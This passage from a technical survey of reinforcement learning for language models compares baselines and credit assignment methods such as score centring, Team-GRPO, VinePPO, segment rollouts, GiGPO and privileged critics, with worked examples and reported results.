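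In the running example, later tokens get an average credit of +0.3 after A and −0.3 after B, because the group mean does not depend on the prefix. If the mean weighted score at one of these tokens is −0.04, the drift is −0.012 after A and +0.012 after B, even when the choice of token has no effect on success.

Score centring removes the drift by subtracting the mean weighted score at each prefix. In the example with x and y, the weighted scores change from +0.24 and −0.32 to +0.28 and −0.28. They now average zero, so a constant baseline has no effect on the expected update. If only x leads to success, the update is +0.14, compared with +0.12 for the cap alone and +0.16 for exact ratios, so centring removes only part of the error from the cap.

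The mean is a sum over the vocabulary, and storing every token's sampling probability would take too much memory. Marek and Ryabinin store the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens and approximate the rest from the trained policy. Using the exact value of the prefix as the baseline would also cancel the drift, but that would require a critic.

To see when the correction matters, they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics while storing the sampling copy's numbers at lower and lower precision. With mild rounding, the uncorrected policy gradient was stable for 800 steps and performed as well as the corrected methods. Score centring's advantage over importance sampling grew as the rounding became coarser.

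When the policies differ more, the sampled returns still measure how good a token is when the *sampling* policy writes the rest, and centring cannot correct for this. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Regularized Score Centering* and add a penalty that keeps the two policies' next-token probabilities close. Combined with capped ratios, the penalty improved the score on AppWorld, a tool-use benchmark, by 14.3% over score centring without the penalty.

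### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

When developers reward diversity, for example with a bonus for differing from the other responses in the group, the leave-one-out mean is no longer independent of the response being credited. Each response affects the others' rewards, and its baseline is the mean of those rewards.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what the algorithm optimises in this case. Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the expected reward of a response $y$, and let $\text{ext}(y)$ be the total expected reward of the other $G-1$ responses when $y$ is in the group. The gradient of the group's total reward credits $y$ with $\text{own}(y) + \text{ext}(y)$. The leave-one-out credit averages

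$$\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y).$$

RLOO and GRPO without standard-deviation normalisation both penalise a response for raising the rewards of the other responses in its group. Gao and colleagues compare this to a zero-sum tournament.

Suppose each response earns a bonus for its average distance from the others. A more distinctive response raises its own bonus and raises the others' bonuses by the same total amount. The group objective counts both, with a total weight of 2, while the leave-one-out credit counts $1 - 1/(G-1)$. The fraction of the bonus that survives is

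$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)},$$

which is 0 for two responses, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight. With two responses, both get the same bonus and it cancels when the algorithm compares them. Tripling the bonus repairs the expected update for groups of four, but no multiplier works for groups of two. Retuning also fails in general when the reward multiplies diversity by quality.

Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which credits each response with $G$ times the change it causes in the group's mean reward, as RLOO already does with ordinary rewards. When a group has only two responses, removing one leaves no pair to compare, so they instead add up both rewards and subtract a baseline estimated from the other response and the rest of the batch.

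The experiments used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. In the first task, the model answered survey questions as a random adult from a given country, and the reward encouraged its answers to match the country's distribution of opinions. In the second, it answered open-ended prompts from NoveltyBench, and the reward multiplied quality by a diversity term. NoveltyBench counts the distinct answers among ten samples and computes a utility score that adds up the quality of the novel ones.

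| Measure | Untrained | GRPO, groups of 2 | Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | GRPO, groups of 8 | Team-GRPO, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey error (lower is better) | 0.197 | 0.491 | 0.081 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| Distinct answers | 4.33 | 2.65 | 4.56 | 3.51 | 4.55 |
| Utility | 4.01 | 3.44 | 4.61 | 4.12 | 4.68 |
| Quality of the first answer | 7.58 | 9.04 | 8.51 | 9.07 | 8.70 |

With groups of two, GRPO moved towards the majority opinion and ended further from the survey results than the untrained model. The theory predicts this, because the penalty for repeating an answer is the same for both responses and so cancels, leaving only the reward for giving a popular one. Plain REINFORCE, which had no group baseline to reduce noise, did better, with an error of 0.131.

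In NoveltyBench results averaged over three training runs per method, GRPO produced better single answers and Team-GRPO produced better sets of answers, as expected from their objectives. The reward model and the benchmark's scorer belong to the same model family, which could have favoured one method, but an unrelated language model also preferred Team-GRPO's sets on a subset of 100 prompts. For groups of four or more, the variance of Team-GRPO's gradient is 1.1 to 2.1 times that of RLOO's.

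### Effects that variance does not explain

Even an admissible baseline can affect which policy training reaches. It leaves the expected update at the current policy unchanged, but it changes the individual updates. Each update changes what the policy samples next, so an unlucky run of samples can become self-reinforcing.

Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, study this for the natural policy gradient, a variant that adjusts the step to the geometry of the policy's probabilities. In their simplest setting, each action $a$ has its own parameter, and sampling it changes that parameter by

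$$\eta\,\frac{r(a) - b}{\pi(a)},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $r(a)$ is the reward and $\pi(a)$ is the action's probability.

Suppose two actions earn 1.0 and 0.8 and the policy chooses between them at even odds. Without a baseline, sampling the worse action raises its parameter by $1.6\eta$, which makes that action more likely to be sampled again. A run of such samples brings its probability exponentially close to 1. With positive probability, the policy never samples the better action again and training settles on the worse one for good. Williams's unit with two positive rewards had a similar risk.

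When the baseline is the policy's value, 0.9, sampling the worse action lowers its parameter by $0.2\eta$. If the policy comes to favour the worse action, the baseline approaches 0.8 and updates from that action shrink towards zero. Mei and colleagues prove that with this baseline and a suitable learning rate, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1. The expected shortfall in reward decreases in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates.

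Lower variance cannot explain this result, because the variance grows without limit as the better action's probability approaches zero, with or without the baseline. Even with the baseline, sampling that action when its probability is 0.01 raises its parameter by about $20\eta$. Mei and colleagues conclude that the baseline works by making updates less aggressive, which stops the policy from committing to an action too early.

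Their proof assumes a finite set of states and actions with separate parameters and an exactly known value. The guarantee does not apply to language models, which share parameters across prompts and are usually trained with ordinary gradients and estimated baselines. Language model training still has the feedback between updates and sampling, since the model generates its own data. According to Mei and colleagues, Chung and colleagues (2020) had already found that a baseline with higher variance can be better at preventing early commitment and can lead to a better final policy. Comparing gradient variance alone may therefore rank two baselines in the wrong order.

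## Monte Carlo rollouts from partial responses

Continuation rollouts estimate the value of a partial response without a critic. The model writes several new endings for the partial response, and the average return of those endings is the estimate. Estimates at several points show where the response became more or less likely to succeed, which a group baseline cannot show because it estimates only one number per prompt. However, continuation rollouts require the model to generate far more text.

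### The vine procedure

Rollouts from intermediate states predate their use on language models. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine et al., 2015) introduced TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far the policy can move in one update, and described two ways to collect data for it. The single-path method runs the policy from start to finish and uses the rewards it observes. The vine method also begins with complete runs, called trunks, and then selects some of the states they passed through. From each selected state it tries several actions, and after each action it runs the policy again for a short rollout to estimate the action's value.

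All branches at a state share the same past, so their returns differ only because of the action and later randomness. Schulman and colleagues reduced the differences due to randomness by using the same sequence of random numbers in every branch. For the same number of action-value estimates, the vine method has much lower variance than the single-path method, but it needs far more simulator calls. It also needs a simulator that can return to an arbitrary state, which rules out training on a physical robot.

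On seven Atari games, the vine method scored higher than the single-path method on two, tied on one and scored lower on four. It scored 7,732.5 points against 1,973.5 on Q\*bert, but 788.4 against 1,908.6 on Seaquest. Each score comes from a single run, and Schulman and colleagues warn that results varied substantially from run to run.

The main obstacle to running Monte Carlo rollouts from an intermediate state is returning to that state. In text generation, the state is the prefix, so returning to it only requires feeding the prefix back to the model, as C3 does with the messages of a team.

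### How VinePPO credits a step

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, brought the procedure to language models. Their starting point was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method that trains a critic alongside the policy and clips large policy changes. VinePPO replaces the critic with rollouts and keeps the rest of PPO. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a response, and a script divides it into steps. On GSM8K, each line is a step. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the script cuts at line breaks and punctuation but not inside formulas. It then tries to split any step longer than 100 characters, for example at an equals sign.
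2. At the prompt and at each boundary between steps, the current policy writes $K$ continuations to the end, and the grader scores them. The default is $K = 9$.
3. The average return of the continuations is the estimated value of that prefix.
4. Each step receives the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it, and all of its tokens share this credit. For the last step, the response's own return takes the place of the value after it.

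If $h_k$ is the prefix before step $k$ and $R_k^{(j)}$ is the return of the $j$-th continuation from it, the value estimate and the credit are

$$\hat{V}(h_k) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_k^{(j)}, \qquad \hat{A}_k = \hat{V}(h_{k+1}) - \hat{V}(h_k).$$

In the running example, one response chooses A and then fails. If four of nine continuations from the prompt succeed, and seven of nine succeed after A, the first step gets a credit of 7/9 − 4/9 = +0.33 and the second gets 0 − 7/9 = −0.78. These are close to the true advantages of +0.3 and −0.8.

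VinePPO uses the continuations only to estimate values and does not train on them, because it has no step credits for them. In TRPO, by contrast, the branch actions do enter the training objective. The current policy has to write the continuations, since continuations from a different model would estimate that model's chance of success.

For any $K$ of at least 1, the resulting gradient is correct on average, and a larger $K$ only reduces the noise. The value estimate after the step replaces the return, and its average is the step's action value. The estimate before the step is a baseline, and it doesn't bias the gradient because the model wrote those continuations independently of the step. In their experiments, Kazemnejad and colleagues also normalised the credits across the batch and used PPO's clipping, and with these changes the gradient is no longer guaranteed to be correct on average.

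### Why a prefix baseline is not enough

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, writes VinePPO's formula as the return of the response minus the estimated value of the prefix, whereas the VinePPO paper uses the difference between two estimated values. The two formulas give the same expected gradient but credit individual responses differently.

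For the response that takes A and fails, exact values give the two steps credits of −0.5 and −0.8 under Zhang's formula, and +0.3 and −0.8 under the paper's. Zhang's formula subtracts a baseline from the return, so the first step's credit still includes the later failure even when the baseline is exact. The paper's formula removes that effect by replacing the return.

Kazemnejad and colleagues ran PPO with $\lambda = 1$, so the credit is the observed return minus the critic's prediction. VinePPO computes the baseline from rollouts instead of the critic, and it also replaces the observed return with a value estimate. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe value estimation as the only difference between the methods. They did not include a version that subtracts rollout values from the observed return, which would have separated the two changes.

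### VinePPO against PPO

The researchers compared VinePPO with methods including PPO, GRPO and RLOO on two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and two datasets, MATH and GSM8K. They first fine-tuned each model on the dataset's worked solutions, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Every method trained on 64 responses per problem, and VinePPO used the hyperparameters that the researchers had tuned for PPO.

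VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, with a larger lead on MATH, the harder dataset. PPO reached 42.8% on MATH with the 7-billion-parameter model. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, which Kazemnejad and colleagues consider valuable because difficult problems with checkable answers are scarce.

VinePPO's iterations were slower, but it needed fewer of them to match PPO's best accuracy.

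| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average PPO iteration on MATH | 80 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Average VinePPO iteration on MATH | 380 seconds | 583 seconds |
| Reduction in iterations to reach PPO's peak | 9x | 2.8x |
| Reduction in time to reach PPO's peak | 3.0x | 1.51x |

The figures for the larger model are consistent with each other. For the smaller model, running a ninth as many iterations, each taking 4.75 times as long, should reduce the total time by a factor of about 1.9, not 3.0. VinePPO's early iterations may have been faster than its average one, which could explain the difference. VinePPO also saves memory because it has no critic. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic and its optimiser take up 112 GB.

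Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained RhoMath with $K$ set to 1, 3 and 9. A single continuation per boundary worked reasonably well, and accuracy rose with each increase in $K$. The extra continuations slowed each iteration, but training converged faster in wall-clock time.

### Testing PPO's critic

To find out why PPO did worse, Kazemnejad and colleagues took prefixes from training responses and estimated each one's value from 256 continuations. They then compared the critic's predictions and VinePPO's nine-continuation averages against these reference estimates.

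The critic made large errors when compared with reference values for DeepSeekMath on MATH, including rating some bad prefixes as good and some good ones as bad. It made these errors even though it scored well on the standard measure, explaining between 70% and 90% of the variance in values. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to about 65%, while VinePPO's share was between 70% and 90% throughout training.

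A second test checked whether the critic gave its highest rating to the best of five possible next steps from the same prefix. For most of training the critic did little better than chance, while VinePPO usually identified the best step. A critic that mainly distinguishes easy problems from hard ones can explain most of the variance and still fail this test, because credit for a step depends on much smaller differences within one problem.

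The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a response, while VinePPO's shrank. Less is left to chance after a longer prefix, so nine continuations from it agree more often. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic memorised familiar openings and could not generalise to the more varied later steps.

The accuracy threshold of 0.05 makes VinePPO look more accurate on prefixes with values near 0 or 1 and less accurate elsewhere. Estimates from nine continuations are always multiples of 1/9, so they can never be within 0.05 of a value of exactly 0.5. When the value is 1/3, they are that close only 27% of the time. An overall accuracy of 70% or more therefore implies that the outcome was already nearly certain at most of the prefixes.

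Consistent with this, most steps in a sample of MATH responses had an advantage close to zero. In a response to a problem about the vertex of a parabola, the two steps that completed the square received +0.2 and +0.5, and the other six received 0. In another problem, the model had to find $g(4)$ from formulas for $f(x)$ and $g(f(x))$. The step where it proposed computing $f(4)$, when it needed the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$, received −0.6, and every other step received 0. GRPO would have penalised all the steps of that response equally.

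Some credits are harder to interpret. In a third example, two lines of algebra received −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contained an error or an insight. A single low estimate at the boundary between them would produce this pattern, because it would lower the first line's credit and raise the second's.

### Counting the continuations

In the VinePPO experiments, all methods trained on the same number of responses, but VinePPO generated much more text. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu et al., 2025) cites an average of about eight steps per MATH response. If the steps are equally long, nine continuations from the prompt and from each of the seven later boundaries add about as many tokens as 40 full responses for every response used in training. GRPO could have used those tokens for more responses or more problems.

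Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. They cut each response at five fixed positions and sampled continuations from each cut to estimate its value. They then added the change in value across each segment to that segment's ordinary GRPO credit. In the main comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH problems with a budget of 12.25 million generated tokens. The rollout method sampled four continuations per cut, which used 91% of its tokens, so it made 50 updates while GRPO made 584.

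The rollout method led by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates, but at the same number of tokens it trailed by 14.3 points in the first five pairs of runs. The table shows results from twelve more pairs.

| Continuations per cut | Accuracy relative to GRPO at equal tokens | Accuracy relative to GRPO at equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
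| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

The deficit is smaller at equal training time because the software generates continuations in large batches and never computes gradients for them. For the same number of tokens, the rollout method took 0.14 GPU-hours and GRPO took 0.43. At equal tokens, the rollout method also trailed by 8 to 10 points on three Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters and by 9.8 points on GSM8K.

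These results do not directly contradict those for VinePPO. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained for up to 1,000 steps and compared the methods' final accuracy, while Singh and colleagues stopped the rollout method after about 50 updates. Rollouts may be a poor use of compute early on, when the model learns a lot from new responses, and a better use once the training problems are nearly exhausted. The two studies also assign credit differently. Singh and colleagues add the value difference to the group credit instead of replacing it, so the noise of the group credit remains. With exact values and no rescaling, the first step of the response that takes A and fails would get −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, which still has the wrong sign.

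Singh and colleagues also tried a variant closer to VinePPO that used only value differences and took four optimisation steps on each batch. In small pilots, reusing samples raised the rollout method's accuracy by 7.7 points for the same number of tokens and lowered GRPO's by 5.9 points. But none of the four variants they tested with finer-grained credit assignment beat standard GRPO, even when given as much training time.

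### Fewer boundaries

Segment Policy Optimization (Guo et al.) saves tokens by estimating values at fewer points. It is unrelated to the single-stream method also abbreviated SPO. It treats a token as a possible turning point if the model gave it a probability below 0.9, and starts a new segment after every five such tokens. A long run of predictable text needs no extra estimates, since the value is unlikely to change within it. Each segment's credit is the difference between the values at its end and its start, as in VinePPO, with each value again estimated from nine continuations.

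With RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, the method reached 56.7%, outperformed VinePPO and generated its samples faster. Segments of two turning points did slightly better than segments of five. Segments of 100 did much worse, and they are close to crediting the whole response at once.

Guo and colleagues update only the low-probability tokens in a segment, and this separate change accounts for part of the gain over GRPO.

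| Method | All tokens updated | Only low-probability tokens updated |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| Segment Policy Optimization | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The advantage of segment credit is 9.3 points without this mask and 3.1 points with it. GRPO could therefore get much of the gain from finer credit here by using the mask, without extra sampling.

The mask also makes the expected gradient depend on the baseline. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, and one parameter sets the log-odds of the first. The scores are +0.05 and −0.95, which average to zero when weighted by probability. The mask removes the first and leaves an average of −0.0475, so a constant positive credit pushes the policy towards the rare token. In the running example, tokens after A get an average GRPO credit of +0.3, so this push would occur whether or not the choice of token affects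 the outcome. Value differences reduce the problem because they average to zero over continuations from the start of each segment.

### Trees that train on their branches

VinePPO discards its continuations after scoring them, but the tree version of Segment Policy Optimization reuses its own. The model writes six first segments for a prompt, continues each with six second segments, and completes each of those in six ways. This gives 216 complete responses, and those on the same branch share a prefix.

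A segment's value is the average return of all the responses below it, and its credit is that value minus the average value of all segments that continue the same prefix. Suppose a tree for the running example has one branch for A and one for B, with five completions each. Four completions succeed after A and one succeeds after B. A then gets a credit of +0.3 and B gets −0.3. After A, each success gets +0.2 and the failure gets −0.8. These credits all equal the true advantages, and the algorithm trains on all 12 segments.

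GRPO has a similar effect when several responses happen to begin with the same tokens. The tree guarantees shared prefixes and uses a separate baseline for each prefix. As with GRPO's group mean, including a segment's own value in the average shrinks its credit by a constant factor, which is 5/6 for six siblings.

The tree also changes how much each part of a response counts. In Guo and colleagues' written training objective, every segment appears once, so there are six first segments and 216 last ones. An unbiased gradient would average within each level before adding the levels together. Without this correction, the last level gets 36 times the weight it should have relative to the first. Training on 216 responses to one problem at once could cause overfitting, so Guo and colleagues spread them over eight iterations. The policy has therefore changed somewhat by the time it trains on the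 later responses.

The experiments with the tree used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning. Training used a context limit of 2,000 tokens at first and 4,000 later. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 under different limits.

| Token limit at test time | Before training | GRPO | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
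| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The tree method's large advantage nearly disappears when the model has enough tokens to finish its reasoning. The model trained with it mostly learned to reach answers in fewer tokens, which Guo and colleagues attribute to more precise credit. During the first phase, the tree method was also ahead of GRPO at equal training time, unlike the rollout method of Singh and colleagues. But it updated only low-probability tokens, while GRPO updated all of them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more precise credit. On GSM8K, restricting GRPO's updates to low-probability tokens had by itself raised accuracy by 7.9 points.

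### When a prefix cannot be restored

Rollouts become harder when the model acts on something outside its own text. An agent may edit files, query a database or order a product. Feeding the earlier text back to the model does not undo these actions. Zhang distinguishes three operations that papers often treat as the same: feeding the text back to the model, resuming the exact internal state of the text generator, and restoring a saved copy of the external environment.

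For a self-contained mathematics problem, the first is usually enough, although small differences from the original generation can add noise. A tool-using agent also needs the third. A program running in an isolated container can often be copied and restored, but a live website cannot, because other users change it, prices and search results move, and the agent cannot take back sent messages. Access limits and hidden session data can also make a second visit differ from the first.

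As with C3, an incomplete restoration can bias the gradient. Suppose approach A deletes a file that approach B needs. After the model takes A, the system returns to the prompt to estimate its value but does not restore the file. New attempts with A still succeed with probability 0.8, but attempts with B always fail, so the estimate averages 0.4 instead of 0.5. If the model takes B, the file is still there and the estimate is correct. The average credits become +0.4 for A and −0.3 for B, and the expected gradient is 0.175 instead of 0.15. Sampling more continuations would not remove this bias, because the baseline depends on which approach the model took.

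Zhang recommends that researchers report which parts of the state they restored and that they repeat nominally identical branches to measure how much the results vary. Repetition reveals only random variation, so it would not expose the missing file, which affects every branch in the same way.

### Pooling visits to the same state

In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) avoid restoring states by using those that the agent happens to visit more than once. They observed that several attempts at the same task often pass through the same web page or room, sometimes repeatedly within one attempt. Their method, GiGPO, collects all actions taken from such a state and compares the returns that followed. This needs no extra rollouts, only a lookup table of visited states.

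The step credit is the return from that point onwards minus the average over all visits to the state, optionally divided by their standard deviation. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor for every step of delay. GiGPO multiplies the step credit by a weight $\omega$, as *State2State* (2026) summarises the method, and adds it to the usual group credit for the whole attempt:

$$A = A^{\text{episode}} + \omega\, A^{\text{step}}.$$

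Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an online shop. In one attempt, the agent opens the wrong item on a results page, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. In another, it moves on to the next page and fails. We assume a discount factor of 0.9, no division by the standard deviation, and a reward of 1 for the purchase, which happens one step after the agent opens the right item.

| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Step credit |
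|---|---|---|
| Opens the right item | 0.900 | +0.357 |
| Opens the wrong item, then recovers | 0.729 | +0.186 |
| Moves to the next page | 0 | −0.543 |

The ranking is sensible, but opening the wrong item gets positive credit because the agent later recovered. GiGPO improves the baseline but keeps the observed return, so what happens after an action still affects its credit. In this respect, GiGPO is more like subtracting the prefix value from the return than like VinePPO.

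The example also breaks the independence condition. The average used to judge the first visit includes the second visit, which happened only because the agent went back. Visits from other attempts do not have this problem, since the agent made them independently.

The pooled visits may also have different prefixes. In the setup that *STAPO* (2026) describes, the model's prompt contains earlier observations and actions as well as the current observation, but GiGPO groups visits only by the current state. An agent that has already inspected the wrong item may be more likely to choose well than one that has just arrived. GiGPO gives both the same baseline, which averages over different prefixes and so is not the value of either one. *STAPO* also allows approximate matches for free-text observations, which can widen these differences.

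With Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, GiGPO beat GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home, and by more than 9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Feng and colleagues report that computing the step credits added less than 0.002% to the training time. Both methods used the same rollouts, so generating more text does not explain GiGPO's gains. The gains depend on how often the agent returns to the same state. Agents do this often in a small simulated home or shop, but rarely in a long mathematical derivation, where almost every prefix is new.

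## Learned value functions as baselines

A critic learns to predict values from responses the policy has already written. It can then estimate the value of every prefix of a new response without generating more text, whereas continuation rollouts need new text for every estimate. A critic also works when the policy writes only one response per prompt. But developers have to train and run a second network, often as large as the policy, and its predictions can be wrong.

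### Fitting a critic to returns

A critic is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number at each position instead of a probability for every token. After the grader has scored a batch of responses, training adjusts the critic's parameters $\phi$ to reduce the squared error

$$\sum_{i,t} \big(V_\phi(h_{i,t}) - R_i\big)^2$$

over all responses $i$ and positions $t$. Every prefix of a response has the same target, the return of the whole response. A good first step in a response that later fails therefore has a target of 0, but such errors average out. In the running example, the target after A is 1 four times in five and 0 once in five, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.8, the true value.

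The critic computes the baselines for a batch before it trains on that batch, so no response's return enters its own baseline. The running estimate in Single-stream Policy Optimization is also updated only after it is used.

Almost every prefix of a long response occurs only once, so the critic has to generalise from similar prefixes. In the VinePPO experiments, PPO's critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five next steps. *Hista and Numca* reports that PPO's critics degenerate towards a coarse group average, which would leave them little advantage over GRPO's baseline. Shan, Zhong and colleagues argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that critics struggle partly because they predict the value in a single pass, which may be too limited a computation for the task.

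### Return minus value, or a difference of values

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) turns the critic's predictions into credits. It starts from the change in predicted value at each token,

$$\delta_t = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t),$$

where the observed return takes the place of $V(h_{t+1})$ at the last token. The credit is a weighted sum of this change and all later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

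At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the credit is the return minus the value, $R - V(h_t)$. At $\lambda = 0$, only the first term remains, so the credit is the difference between two values. Using predictions in place of the observed return is called bootstrapping.

For the response that takes A and then fails, the exact value rises by 0.3 at the first step and falls by 0.8 at the second, so the first step gets a credit of $0.3 - 0.8\lambda$. This credit is +0.3, the true advantage, at $\lambda = 0$ and falls to −0.5 at $\lambda = 1$. With an exact critic, lowering $\lambda$ reduces noise without adding bias.

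In the earlier example, the inaccurate critic estimated the value after A as 0.1 instead of 0.8. The expected gradient on the first choice is then $-0.025 + 0.175\lambda$. This equals the true gradient of 0.15 only at $\lambda = 1$, and training moves towards the worse approach if $\lambda$ is below 1/7.

In a long response, even a $\lambda$ close to 1 can mean heavy bootstrapping. The weight of the observed return shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ with each later token, so with $\lambda = 0.95$ it is 0.006 after 100 tokens.

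According to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), Open-Reasoner-Zero used plain PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and substantially improved benchmark results. CARL is a method for models that use tools. Like VinePPO, it credits each segment of a response with the difference between two values, but it takes both values from a critic.

A difference of values needs a more accurate critic. Explained variance is the usual measure of accuracy:

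$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

A critic's explained variance is 1 when its predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than a constant. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which introduced CARL, reports that CARL overtook a PPO baseline when explained variance first passed 0.60, after about 100 updates with a 7-billion-parameter model and about 150 with a 3-billion-parameter one. Two models are too few to establish a threshold, but the timing fits the theory.

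### Showing the critic what the policy cannot see

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a privileged value function. It predicts $V_\phi(h_t, z)$, where $z$ is additional information that is independent of the current token given the prefix. For example, $z$ can include a reference answer, or the other responses in the group (the siblings) and their rewards.

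On this view, the leave-one-out mean is an untrained critic that uses only the siblings' rewards, not the prefix. Earlier work used privileged critics to train simulated robots. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) show in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that such a critic can use any signal that depends on the environment's state without biasing the gradient.

Hidden information that affects the outcome, such as which of two test suites was randomly chosen to grade a program, can make even an ideal critic more accurate. By contrast, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) point out in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that a reference answer makes the true value easier to learn but doesn't change it, because the prompt already determines the answer.

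Sibling responses can help a real critic because they are direct evidence of how often the current policy succeeds, which the critic does not know exactly. An ideal critic would gain nothing from them, because for a fixed policy, independent siblings contain no information about how this response will continue. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the benefit of siblings as a reduction in the uncertainty that remains when the critic sees only the prefix.

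### Four tests of privileged critics

Venkatraman and colleagues compared the group mean, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic on three kinds of task. Reasoning Gym is a collection of generated puzzles. In CodeIO, the model predicts a program's output from its input, or finds a possible input for a given output. In Sudoku, the model fills one cell per turn. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 in all runs and used $\lambda = 1$ for both critics.

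| Task | Responses per prompt | Hidden information | Seeds | Final training reward, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 1 | Reference answer | 2 | Privileged critic, ordinary critic |
| Reasoning Gym | 8 | Reference answer | 2 | Privileged critic, ordinary critic, group mean |
| CodeIO | 4 | Three siblings and their rewards | 3 | Privileged critic, group mean, ordinary critic |
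| Sudoku | 4 | Solved grid | 3 | Privileged critic, group mean, ordinary critic |

The ordinary critic did worse than the group mean on Sudoku and slightly worse on CodeIO. To judge a half-filled Sudoku grid, it has to work out whether the entries fit a complete solution, which means solving much of the puzzle. The privileged critic only has to compare the entries with the solved grid. The CodeIO result applies more widely, because any task with groups provides sibling responses, even if it has no reference answer.

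The privileged critic had higher explained variance than the ordinary one in all four experiments. The gap was largest on Sudoku and smallest on Reasoning Gym with groups of eight, and the differences in reward followed the same pattern, as expected if hidden information helps by reducing noise. At $\lambda = 1$, hidden information should have no other effect, although the policy loss drops tokens whose probability has changed too much since sampling, so baselines could shift the expected update slightly.

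The two critics had the same training settings and computing resources. The group-mean runs used the same policy settings and about the same number of responses, but two fewer machines on each task (two instead of four on Reasoning Gym, three instead of five on CodeIO, and four instead of six on Sudoku). The comparison covers only rewards during training, with no separate test set.

A further experiment on Reasoning Gym lowered the policy's $\lambda$ from 1 to about 0.99989. At the first token of an 8,192-token response, the observed return then keeps about 40% of its weight. Rewards rose significantly with both kinds of critic, so the benefit of a small amount of bootstrapping outweighed its bias here. Studies that compare only $\lambda = 0.95$ with $\lambda = 1$ would not test values in this range.

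### TETHER: mixing the critic with the group

An untrained critic can be much worse than the group mean, so Venkatraman and colleagues also propose TETHER, a baseline that begins as the leave-one-out mean and moves towards the critic as the critic improves:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,b_i + \rho\,V_\phi(h_{i,t}).$$

Here $b_i$ is the leave-one-out mean and $\rho$ is the critic's weight. After each batch, the algorithm finds the weight that would have predicted the returns with the smallest squared error, which is

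$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\sum (R_i - b_i)(V_{i,t} - b_i)}{\sum (V_{i,t} - b_i)^2}.$$

The numerator is positive if the critic's estimate and the actual return tend to lie on the same side of the group's estimate. The new $\rho$ is 95% of the old one plus 5% of $\hat{\rho}$. It applies only from the next batch onwards, which keeps the baseline admissible.

Suppose the model solves a prompt half the time and writes four responses. The leave-one-out mean then has an expected squared error of 0.083. If the critic's squared error at the prompt is also 0.083 and its error is independent of the group's, the best mixture gives each estimate a weight of 0.5 and has half the expected squared error of either one.

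TETHER ended with higher rewards than the ordinary critic on all four tasks in its evaluation: Reasoning Gym with groups of eight, CodeIO, Sudoku and MiniF2F. MiniF2F is a set of formal mathematics problems, for which the researchers used Qwen3.5-4B. TETHER beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and MiniF2F and matched it on CodeIO. It thus made the critic safer to use, but the group mean, which needs no critic, still did better on Sudoku. On CodeIO, the privileged critic beat the group mean. It read the siblings' full responses, while TETHER used only their rewards.

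Surprisingly, $\rho$ rose highest on Sudoku, where the ordinary critic had performed worst. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the poor critic held back the policy early in training, and that the policy never caught up even after the critic became accurate. TETHER avoids part of this damage because $\rho$ starts at 0.

*EVPO* (2026) instead uses the critic as its baseline when explained variance is positive and the group mean otherwise.

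### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

The strongest early evidence for critics in long reasoning came from work that fixed a failure of PPO. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with standard PPO. The model's responses became much shorter, and its accuracy on AIME fell to 5.6%.

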